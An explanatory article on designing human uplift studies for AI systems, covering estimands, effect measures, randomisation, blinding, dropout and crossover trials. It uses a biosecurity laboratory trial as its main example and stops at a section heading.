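# Designing human uplift studies: control groups, participant expertise and pre-registration

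## What does a human uplift study estimate?

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers usually give two groups the same task, allow one to use a chatbot and the internet and the other only the internet, and compare their performance. The method comes from the randomised controlled trials that doctors have long used to test drugs. AI developers, governments and research institutes use it to judge whether a model increases the risk of misuse, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Economists and others run similar experiments to find out whether AI makes lawyers or programmers more productive.

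*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of practitioners conducted for the American research organisation RAND, defines a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to an AI system, or use of it, affects human performance on a task relative to a control group. In other words, it estimates what a person can do with the model that the same person could not do without it.

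### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

Most testing of AI models relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that the model answers by itself. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and a developer can rerun them on the day a new model is ready. But they don't measure how much of the model's ability a person can use. They also don't compare what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. A model may correctly answer a question that anyone could have looked up in ten minutes, in which case access to the model makes little difference.

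Researchers can measure how much of a model's performance is lost when people use it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b on 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Most of the questions were in mathematics, and the rest were in physics and moral reasoning. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have long overtaken them. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions unaided and others in conversation with one of the models. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8b when the models worked alone, but the gap shrank to 9 points when people used them, or to 5 when people first tried the question themselves. A model's solo accuracy on a question was also a weak predictor of how much it would improve people's answers to that question, with a correlation of 0.26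 or 0.27 depending on the set-up, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Users lowered accuracy by leaving things out when they typed their questions, but raised it by catching some of the model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes to catch. Uplift therefore can't be estimated by reducing a benchmark score by a fixed amount or proportion.

A biology study with stronger models and much longer sessions found the same pattern. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments up to 13 hours for problems relevant to biosecurity, with or without access to leading models of mid-2025. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 out of 1, while novices using models scored 0.25. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices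 with models did better than the best model alone, scoring 0.28 against 0.21. This exception is somewhat suspect, because a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online. The gap between what models score alone and what novices achieve with them may be even wider on tasks that require practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial in a physical laboratory, warns that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate a model's effect on laboratory work.

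### One person, two outcomes

Suppose a participant, Ana, attempts a task and scores 1 if she completes it and 0 if she does not. Her potential outcomes are the score she would get with the AI system, written Y(1), and the score she would get without it, written Y(0). The effect of the AI system on Ana is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

Researchers can never observe that difference directly. If Ana gets the chatbot, they observe Y(1) but not Y(0), the result she would have had without it. They cannot recover Y(0) by taking the chatbot away and asking her to repeat the task, because she would then have experience with the task that she lacked the first time.

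Researchers therefore give up on Ana and go for the average. Write E for the average over everybody in the population of interest. The quantity they want is

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The right-hand side requires only the average result if everyone had AI and the average result if no one did, so we no longer need both outcomes from the same person. Two different groups can supply these averages, provided that each group resembles the whole population. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI system, then ability, patience and prior knowledge have no influence on which group a person joins. Each group's average then estimates the result for the whole population with or without AI, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect.

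If participants choose whether to use the AI system, comparing users with non-users does not reliably measure the system's effect. Suppose the system has no effect, but the people who choose it are more capable. Without it, 20% of them would succeed, compared with 10% of the others. The comparison would then show a gain of 10 percentage points, all of it due to the difference in ability.

Even with random assignment, a small trial can put most of its able participants in one group by chance. The argument also assumes that one participant's assignment has no effect on another's result, and that "access to the AI system" means the same thing for everyone who gets it. Paskov and colleagues heard from their interviewees that language models make both assumptions harder to meet. Participants talk to each other and pass on what they have learned from a chatbot. One practitioner working on a cybersecurity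 study noticed that the model refused more requests after an update, so people tested in different months would not have received the same treatment.

### Three ways to state one difference

Suppose that 10% of participants succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it. The literature reports such a result in three ways. Their names come from medicine, where the outcome was usually an illness and its probability was called a "risk". Here, "risk" means the probability of success.

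The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, or 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 15% / 10% = 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176, with AI and 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111, without it, so the odds ratio is about 1.59.

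The three measures can drift a long way apart, as two more invented cases with the same risk ratio show:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 1.59 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The top row corresponds to five extra successes per thousand people who try, and the bottom row to three hundred. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but can be several times as large when success is common.

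Zhang and colleagues report that novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The ratio of those two rates is roughly 3.4, while the odds ratio is about 3.9, and rounding in the published rates could easily explain the difference between 3.9 and 4.16. Since they label the interval an odds-ratio interval, the 4.16 is most likely an odds ratio too. Reading it as a ratio of success rates would overstate the gain, although the gain is large either way.

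An average effect also does not show how many people AI helped. Suppose 10% succeed unaided and 15% succeed with AI. AI may have helped 5 people in every 100 and harmed none, or it may have helped 12 and misled 7 who would have succeeded alone. The two rates determine only the difference between the number helped and the number harmed. In this case, the number of people who could do the task only with AI lies anywhere between 5 and 15 in 100, and randomisation alone cannot narrow that range.

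### Five points of what?

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. In an uplift study, its definition must specify a population, a form of AI access, a comparison, a task and a time. A difference of 5 points means little without these details, because changing any of them can change the correct answer, even if every trial is perfectly run.

The estimate depends on who takes part. Suppose the invented 10% and 15% came from history students. Trained biologists might complete the same task 90% of the time without AI, so an AI system could raise their success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Experience with AI also matters. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

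"AI access" leaves several choices unspecified. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could move between several models and check one against another, which is a different treatment from access to a single chatbot. The effect of being offered AI can also differ from the effect of using it. If half the people offered a chatbot never open it, and the offer alone does nothing for them, then an average gain of 5 points across everyone offered it amounts to an average gain of 10 points among those who used it.

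The choice of comparison can change the result just as much, since an AI system that is much better than a search engine may add almost nothing for people who already have last year's model. Another interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so even those working "without AI" had tools.

For the effect of the task, one study is enough. On a test about human pathogens, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' control condition scored 0.10 and those with language models scored 0.41. On a long virology design problem the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, which is no gain at all. The researchers suspect that the difference lies in what they handed out: for the long problem everyone received the key published paper, so nobody needed help in finding it. (They also left a required part of the instructions out by accident, so that result is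 shakier than the other.)

An uplift study's result depends on how long participants work and how much time users have had to get better with the model. Scores with language models rose over the working period on most of the tests, while scores without them stayed largely flat, so an earlier cut-off would have shown a smaller difference. One of RAND's interviewees complained that people conflate how well users perform with AI today with how well they would perform if a developer released the model and users had a few years to get better at it. An uplift study estimates today's performance, but decisions about safety often depend on performance after those few years.

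*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, gives a sentence template that requires all these parts. For the invented case, it would read roughly as follows: among adults with no training in biology, offering a given chatbot in addition to ordinary internet search raised the share who completed the task within eight hours from 10% to 15%, compared with internet search alone. A full version adds the confidence interval and a warning that wider claims need further evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what its study supports.

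Whether a study estimates its intended estimand is a question of validity, and researchers distinguish several kinds. Internal validity concerns whether AI access, rather than something else, caused the difference observed in the study. It is weakened when people in the control group secretly use a chatbot. External validity concerns whether the result applies to other people, settings and times, for example whether a result from paid students applies to an actual attacker. Construct validity concerns whether the measures reflect what they are meant to measure, for example whether a multiple-choice test reflects skill at a laboratory bench. Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. A study that runs for weeks in ordinary surroundings is closer to real use, but it also gives the control group more opportunity to use AI against the rules. Good randomisation does not make up for a badly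 chosen task either, a combination that *Principles and Guidelines* says produces "a credible answer to the wrong question".

### The trouble with the word "uplift"

The word "uplift" suggests that a study will find an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no increase in performance. They cite as an example a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues with experienced open-source programmers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label, arguing that the word biases how people design and report studies. It prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

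Organisations also use "uplift" differently. According to the same guidelines, RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has applied the word to changes between successive versions of a model, with no human performance involved. Machine learning work on targeting commonly uses the word in another sense. *Orthogonal Uplift Learning with Permutation-Invariant Representations for Combinatorial Treatments* (2026), for example, uses "individualized uplift" to mean the average effect among people who share the same recorded traits.

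Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint after a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they wrote that the notion of uplift "is not well defined" and is therefore hard to measure. They would start from an explicit picture of the attacker and use it to choose the outcome, which might be task completion in one scenario and a measured quantity in another. That is sound advice for defining an estimand. The term "uplift" is now established, and it does little harm as long as it means the change in performance in either direction, so that a study can find an uplift of zero or less.

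### Who runs these studies

Nobody keeps a register of uplift studies, so the RAND interviews are perhaps the best source on the people who work on them. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed the 16 who agreed. They found the experts through a quick literature review and then through one another's recommendations. Seven interviewees worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each in government, at an AI company and elsewhere. Fourteen of the 16 institutions were in the United States. Ten interviewees had worked on only one uplift study.

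The conversations covered 16 studies, including 15 randomised trials that compared people with and without access to a language model. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Biology was the most common subject, covered by six studies. Seven of the 16 aimed at least partly to find out whether AI could enable worst-case misuse by an attacker. Researchers mostly used convenience samples, recruiting through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

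These figures reflect a circle of acquaintances more than the whole field. AI companies run their own uplift studies, but only one company employee took part in the interviews. RAND also published the work, under the title *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a series whose papers may not have been peer reviewed. Still, the interviews cover studies that a literature search would miss. Nine of the 16 studies had been published and four were under review, but the interviewees did not expect the other three to be published at all, for commercial or security reasons. Even published reports can lack basic details. One interviewee said that model cards, the reports developers issue with a new model, often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through an intensive planning exercise.

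## How does a trial with separate groups work?

In a between-subjects trial, each participant works either with AI or without it, and researchers compare the two groups, called arms. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, on average. The rest of the procedure is meant to keep them alike in everything except AI access until all results are collected.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues describe an eight-week trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research organisation formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The team recruited 153 novices and gave 77 of them leading chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five laboratory tasks: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, producing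 a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome, which the team named in advance as its main test, was whether a participant completed all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

### Before the draw

The team advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be adults, free for all eight weeks and able to follow written instructions in English. They could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half of the participants had a background in biological subjects, so "novice" here means someone with little laboratory experience, who may still know some biology.

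The team also turned away anyone who would not accept random assignment. Someone who joined only to use the chatbots would probably quit if assigned to the internet arm, and if enough people did that, the two arms would no longer be similar.

Everyone then took safety training and a four-hour general course on using language models before being assigned to an arm. If only the AI arm had taken the course, the team could not have separated the effect of the chatbots from that of four extra hours of teaching. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that training in AI tools can introduce confounding variables, which are differences between the arms other than the one under study. Training people before assignment also helps because those who know their arm may pay more or less attention in class. One drawback is that 76 people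 spent four hours learning to use a tool they could not use in the trial.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting background information before random assignment too, because people's answers may change once they know their arm. Active Site gave its opening surveys at the fifth session, when participants had already worked for several days with or without AI, and gave a reasoning test at the end. The late timing hardly matters for age or education, but it matters more for attitudes to language models, so the similarity the team found between the arms on those questions is a less reliable check that the groups started out alike.

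### The draw

Participants first chose a morning or an afternoon session, and Active Site then randomly assigned them to arms separately within each session. This is called stratification. Researchers divide people by some trait and randomise within each division, so that the trait is spread about evenly across the arms. Active Site stratified by session because the two arms worked in separate spaces, and each session needed enough benches in both.

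*Principles and Guidelines* recommends stratifying by expertise and experience with AI instead. For trials of fewer than 500 people, it also recommends assigning people at random in small blocks, which keeps the arms close to equal in size. Active Site's simpler draw balanced the arms well on prior biology experience, which was probably the most important trait and averaged 5.0 out of 30 in the AI arm and 4.4 in the internet arm. It balanced education less well, as 12 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree and only 3 in the internet arm did. Anyone who compares dozens of traits will find a few gaps like that, and the usual measures of statistical uncertainty already allow for them.

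A researcher who controls the random assignment could repeat it until the groups looked promising. Active Site gave the job to an independent statistician, whose program took its randomness from a public source, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's "randomness beacon", which publishes time-stamped random numbers at regular intervals. The team registered in advance which time stamps it would use, which committed it to numbers that nobody yet knew. The same program with the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same list of assignments, so an outsider could later run the program on the published numbers and check that the list had not changed.

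Even a fair assignment list can lead to biased groups if the people who admit participants see it early. In a trial that admits participants one at a time, a recruiter who knows that the next place is in the AI arm may save it for a promising applicant, perhaps without meaning to. Allocation concealment means hiding the next assignment from whoever decides on admission. Active Site drew all 153 assignments in a single batch after admission and training, so no admission decisions remained. The statistician loaded the list directly into the study database, which hid each person's arm, and the staff had no access to the list.

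### Eight weeks in separate rooms

Participants worked alone towards a stated goal for each task, without a protocol and without technical help from staff. They could make as many attempts as they liked and, once past the pipetting task, could work on several tasks in parallel. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet arm.

If people in the AI arm passed a chatbot's advice to the other arm, the difference between the arms would shrink. Separate rooms prevent this, but the rooms themselves can affect the results. If the incubator in one room were less reliable, only that arm would suffer, and no statistical test could distinguish the damage from an effect of AI. Researchers therefore have to match the rooms as carefully as the participants.

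Graders could not be allowed to know where the samples came from, so each participant had a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use and a code, such as WZQZ, which they kept secret and used only to submit samples. Staff who worked out that Wise Wolf had a chatbot still could not tell which samples were Wise Wolf's.

Anyone who collected the samples would see who was working with AI, so the team gave this job to two coordinators, called "sample couriers", who had no part in the design, scoring or analysis. The team also mixed samples from both arms and scored them in batches. Otherwise, if samples from the two rooms regularly arrived at different times, scorers could have worked out which arm each sample came from.

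### Participants know which arm they are in

In a drug trial, the control group can take a dummy pill so that neither patient nor doctor knows who has the real one, but there is no convincing dummy chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. This makes the screens look alike but does not hide from participants whether they have AI help. A weaker model could serve as a placebo, but the trial would then measure the advantage of one model over another.

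People who know which arm they are in may behave differently. Those with a chatbot may work harder because the tool is new to them, or because they guess that the researchers hope it will help. In the control arm, some may lose heart at having missed out, which psychologists call resentful demoralisation. This makes AI look more useful than it is. Others may try to prove that they can manage without AI (compensatory rivalry), which makes it look less useful. Because these reactions bias the result in opposite directions, researchers can't correct for them with a standard adjustment.

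The problem is worse when participants have a stake in the result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), all five participants were also co-authors. They tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, either by hand or with an AI agent. They acknowledge that they may have behaved as the hypothesis required, and they published detailed logs of their sessions so that others could look for signs of this.

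In Active Site's trial, participants in both arms reported the same average effort in the first week (5.7) on a standard workload questionnaire, and similar effort in the last (5.4 in the internet arm, 5.1 in the AI arm). Almost equal numbers dropped out of each arm. Over the same weeks, the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it did. Participants in the internet arm may have felt that they were missing something, but there is no sign that they gave up. However, self-reported effort could easily miss a modest change.

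Whether participants' expectations distort a result depends on the research question. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers must decide whether to treat expectations as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. A person who tried to misuse a chatbot would know that he was using one, and his confidence in it would be part of its effect on him. An estimate of that real-world effect should therefore include expectations in the AI arm. They are a problem when the aim is to isolate a model's ability or to compare models tested in different studies. Rivalry and demoralisation in the control arm distort the result in either case, because people who lack AI outside a trial have not just been denied it by random assignment.

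Blinding the graders and analysts protects only the stages after the participant has finished. A grader who expects AI to help may mark borderline answers from the AI arm generously, and an analyst who knows which arm each participant was in may find plausible reasons to exclude an inconvenient case. For written work, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying data, shuffling the order and using graders with no other role in the study. Even then, graders may recognize a chatbot's prose style and infer the arm, a problem that doesn't arise when they assess a physical product such as a tube of cells.

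In Active Site's trial, instruments made most of the measurements, which left less room for generous grading. The staff still had to make decisions, such as lowering the success threshold for virus production after the laboratory work had ended. They did not yet know who had been in which arm, so they could not have picked a threshold to favor one arm. They also finished the analysis plan and the code before learning the assignments.

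### Who counts in the analysis

Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions: 13 in the AI arm and 12 in the internet arm. Two of the 13 in the AI arm left within 48 hours and never opened a chatbot.

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all these people in the arms to which they were randomly assigned. The two who never opened a chatbot still count in the AI arm, and four people who admitted to occasional AI use still count in the internet arm. The analysis therefore estimates the effect of offering people AI, including those who ignore the offer or drop out. It compares the groups as assigned because those are the only groups that randomisation made alike.

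Active Site used intention-to-treat for its primary analysis and counted the 25 participants who left as failing any task they had not finished. That rule is reasonable when the outcome is completing a task, because someone who leaves before finishing has not completed it.

The rule does not work for a test score, because a person who misses the test has no score. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor for school science in which 929 students took the first test and only 644 took the last. The control arm lost 33.2% of its students and the AI arm lost 27.7%. Among those who stayed, the AI arm averaged 13.95 marks and the control arm 11.39, after statistical adjustment. Suppose the students missing from the AI arm would have averaged only 11.39. By a rough calculation, the two arms would then be equal only if those missing from the control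 arm would have averaged about 17, well above the average of either group that stayed. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though it could have changed its size.

The direction of the bias depends on who drops out. If the control participants who find the tasks hardest leave, the stronger ones remain, so the control average rises and the apparent effect of AI shrinks. *Principles and Guidelines* gives this example but wrongly claims that it inflates the effect. AI would look better than it is if weaker participants left the AI arm or stronger ones left the control arm.

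Researchers can at least test whether dropout differs between arms. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two online experiments on whether a warning makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. In the second, 7.9% of the control arm left after assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% in two arms that received different warnings. The difference between 7.9% and 11.6% was borderline significant (P = 0.064), so the researchers repeated their combined analysis without the 11.6% arm and got nearly the same result.

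The main alternative to intention-to-treat is a per-protocol analysis, which keeps only the people who followed the plan in order to estimate what AI does for them. In Active Site's trial, participants qualified if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeded in all five tasks before the end. An independent committee of three applied this rule without knowing which arm each participant was in. The rule left 128 people, 64 in each arm.

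### What Active Site found

In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three tasks of the primary outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm. The team tested only whether AI was better, so the P value of 0.759 means that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. With only nine successes in total, the comparison is very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better.

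The table shows the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, in percentage points, for both sets of participants.

| Outcome | Difference, all 153 | P | Difference, per-protocol 128 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | −1.4 | 0.759 | −1.6 | 0.754 |
| Pipetting | +4.2 | 0.329 | +3.1 | 0.408 |
| Cell culture | +13.6 | 0.059 | +17.2 | 0.025 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 | 0.752 | −3.1 | 0.745 |
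| Virus production | +6.3 | 0.192 | +6.3 | 0.241 |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 | 0.290 | +4.7 | 0.280 |

In the full set, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of those without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the conventional cut-off of P = 0.05. In the per-protocol set, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.

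Excluding people who stopped attending can bias the per-protocol result, because they decide whether to stay after being assigned to an arm, and the arm can influence that decision. Suppose that AI has no effect, that 60 of 100 people succeed in each arm, and that 20 leave each arm early. In the AI arm, all 20 leavers were failing. In the control arm, 10 of the 20 had already succeeded and saw no reason to stay. The per-protocol success rates are then 60 out of 80, or 75%, with AI and 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, without it. AI appears to raise the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, even though it has no effect and both arms lost the same number of people. Intention-to-treat analysis gives the correct result of 60% in each arm.

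There is no evidence that this happened in Cambridge. The published counts imply that two of the 13 people excluded from the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture, as had two of the 12 excluded from the internet arm, so the excluded groups performed about equally badly. But nobody knows how the others would have done had they stayed. The attendance rule also has a small flaw. Anyone who completed all five tasks is included, however often they came, so inclusion depends partly on success, which is the outcome being studied. This could have affected at most nine people, because only nine completed even the three core tasks.

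The team ran four secondary tests, one for each task after pipetting, and did not adjust for the number of tests, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill. Even if AI had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 nearly one time in five. The tests were also one-sided, counting only differences in AI's favour, so two-sided tests would roughly double both cell-culture P values.

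Still, AI probably did help with cell culture. People in the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts rather than four. But 13.6 points is a safer estimate of the effect than 17.2.

The team also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it, and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm had the higher count at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than winning 21 of 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a few extra starters can keep an arm ahead for many later steps. The result also depends on which steps were chosen. On the pre-registered milestone for virus production, the internet arm was very slightly ahead, 13.2% to 13.0%, but the list of steps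 used an easier mark for partial success.

Modelling each task separately, using the furthest step each person reached, avoids counting the same lead several times. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. None of these figures is conclusive, but together they suggest a benefit that the pass-or-fail outcome missed. After their own laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues had already argued that uplift studies should record success at several points along a protocol instead of testing once whether uplift occurred.

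The results for single tasks also need caution because participants chose what to work on and when, and could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. The AI arm may therefore have led in virus production partly because more of its participants were allowed to try it. The comparison between arms is still randomised, but it cannot show whether AI helped with the task itself or only helped people reach it.

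### What the trial left out

Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory. They had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, but they did not have to obtain anything from outside or set up a workspace. The team also simplified the cloning task and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to complete them as a sequence. The trial therefore measured skill at individual laboratory tasks, not whether a novice could organise and complete a whole project alone, with or without AI.

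These omissions shift the result in different directions. A project can fail at more points than a set of exercises, so the true rate of success from start to finish would presumably be lower in both arms. But some of the omitted work is planning and reading, where a chatbot may help more than it does with lab work.

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, says the trial may understate how much the same models could help people with more practice using AI. He also stresses that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do, and that a trial of AI help for expert teams would be much harder to run.

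One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the companies whose chatbots were tested belong. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, which was consulted on the design and authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial. According to the METR account, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out during that time.

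## When should each participant work both with and without AI?

In a crossover trial, every participant works both with and without AI, in a randomly assigned order. In the simplest version, half the participants have AI in the first of two periods and work without it in the second, and the other half do the reverse. Researchers then compare each person's results with and without AI.

When participants work both with and without AI, the order has to vary because people change between sessions. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, give the example of a study in which everyone solves problems first in silence and then with background music. If scores rise, the music may have helped, or people may have got used to the problems. Meta's study of cyberattack skills, in which everyone worked without AI first, has the same weakness. Counterbalancing,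 which means starting half the participants with AI and half without, separates the effect of AI from the effect of going second.

### Comparing people with themselves

Suppose four people would score as follows out of 100, and that the order makes no difference.

| Participant | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Ben | 70 | 92 | 22 |
| Chloe | 45 | 66 | 21 |
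| Dev | 75 | 94 | 19 |

A crossover trial finds the average difference, 20 points. A between-subjects trial with the same four people could give a very misleading estimate. If chance put Ana and Chloe in the AI arm, that arm would average 52 and the control arm 72.5, so AI would appear to lower scores by 20.5 points. If Ben and Dev got the AI instead, it would appear to raise scores by 60.5 points. These people differ from each other far more than AI changes any of them, and a crossover removes those differences by subtracting each person's score without AI from their score with it.

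The size of the gain depends on how closely a person's two scores go together. Let N be the number of participants, σ² the variance of scores in each condition (the square of the standard deviation), and r the correlation between a person's score with AI and the same person's score without it. A between-subjects trial has N/2 people in each arm, so the variance of its estimate is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

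In a crossover, each person supplies a difference between two correlated scores. The variance of one such difference is σ² + σ² − 2rσ², or 2σ²(1 − r), and averaging over N people gives

2σ²(1 − r)/N

The second variance divided by the first is (1 − r)/2. If r is zero, the crossover still halves the variance, because everyone contributes two scores instead of one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) make the same point about medical trials in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, where they note that half the sample is enough even before any benefit from comparing people with themselves. At r = 0.6 the ratio is 0.2, so a crossover with 20 people is as precise as a study that splits 100 people between two groups.

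But each of those 20 people works twice, so it may be fairer to compare 40 sessions with 100. The saving is greatest when participants are hard to find, and smaller when each session is expensive.

Researchers get this precision only if they keep each person's scores paired in the analysis, and many don't. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 72% presented their results as if they came from two separate groups. Only 23% reported a standard error or similar measure that accounted for the pairing. Dropout is also a bigger problem than in a trial with separate groups, because someone who misses the second period leaves no difference between periods to analyse.

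### The price of going second

The calculation so far assumed no carryover, meaning that nothing from the first period affects the second. But someone who has watched a chatbot solve a problem may remember how it did so and then do better without AI than she otherwise would.

Write τ for the true effect of AI, p for what anybody gains by going second, c₁ for carryover from working with AI first, and c₀ for carryover from working without it first. The average difference between a score with AI and a score without it is then

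AI first: τ − p − c₁

AI second: τ + p + c₀

average of the two: τ − (c₁ − c₀)/2

Researchers vary the order so that the practice gain p cancels. Carryover also cancels if it is equal in both orders. Penn State's *15.2*, a lesson on the disadvantages of crossover trials, stresses that only a difference in carryover biases the result. The estimate is off by half that difference.

Suppose people score 40 without AI, AI adds 20 points, and practice adds 5 points to everyone's second score. Suppose also that only participants who start with AI gain another 10 points in their second session, from what they learned while using it.

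| Group | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 60 (with AI) | 55 (without) | 5 |
| AI second | 40 (without) | 65 (with AI) | 25 |

The average of 5 and 25 is 15, although the true effect is 20. The error comes from the second period. In the first period, the trial is an ordinary between-subjects trial, and the difference of 60 − 40 gives the correct 20 points. In the second, the difference is only 65 − 55 = 10 because the people now working without AI are still benefiting from having used it. Ho and Min prove that the standard pooled estimate is a weighted average of the two periods' estimates, so an error in the second period always affects the pooled estimate unless that period gets no weight.

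Carryover can also inflate the estimated uplift. People who first struggle with a task alone may be quicker to notice a chatbot's mistakes, and people who start with a chatbot may stop trying once they lose it. If losing the chatbot lowered the latter group's scores by 6 points, and nothing else carried over, the estimate would be 23. Researchers therefore can't assume that a crossover result is a lower limit on uplift.

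Researchers also can't reliably check for unequal carryover afterwards. They used to test for it and analyse only the first period if the result was positive. According to Penn State's lesson, this two-step procedure finds false effects too often, partly because the two tests are correlated. The carryover test also has low power because it compares the two groups' total scores, which include the differences in ability that the crossover was meant to remove. With 20 participants, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.6 between each participant's two scores, the standard error of that comparison is 16 points, so the test would usually miss a 10-point difference in carryover.

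A larger crossover trial has less random error but the same bias, so its confidence interval is more likely to miss the true value. With 100 participants and the same invented figures, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from 11.5 to 18.5 and miss the true value of 20. Counting bias and chance together, a crossover has a smaller typical error than a between-subjects trial up to about 51 participants (6.4 points against 8.9 with 20 people) and a larger one after that. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* found a similar reversal in simulated drug trials. When carryover was very large and the sample was big enough, a trial with separate groups was better than a crossover at detecting an effect.

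### Two tasks and two orders

Since nobody can attempt the same task afresh, researchers need two tasks of similar difficulty that call for the same skills. If everyone did task P with AI and task Q without it, however, and Q happened to be 8 points harder, AI would seem to add 8 points that it had nothing to do with. The remedy is to combine both orders with both pairings of task and condition, which takes four groups:

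| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P with AI | Q without |
| 2 | Q with AI | P without |
| 3 | P without | Q with AI |
| 4 | Q without | P with AI |

Each task now appears equally often with and without AI, and equally often in each period. If task Q is harder, it lowers the averages with and without AI by the same amount.

Some pairs of tasks are still unsuitable. If AI adds 30 points on P and 10 on Q, the 20-point average describes its effect on neither task. Both tasks must also leave room for improvement, because a participant who gets the maximum score without AI can't score higher with it. In a teaching example from the University of York's *Cross-over trials*, many students reached the maximum of 108 on an accuracy test.

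The more alike tasks P and Q are, the more closely people's scores on them will correlate, which makes the trial more precise. But similarity also tends to increase carryover, because what people learn from P is more useful on Q. Tasks different enough to prevent carryover may no longer measure the same ability.

### Why a break does not erase learning

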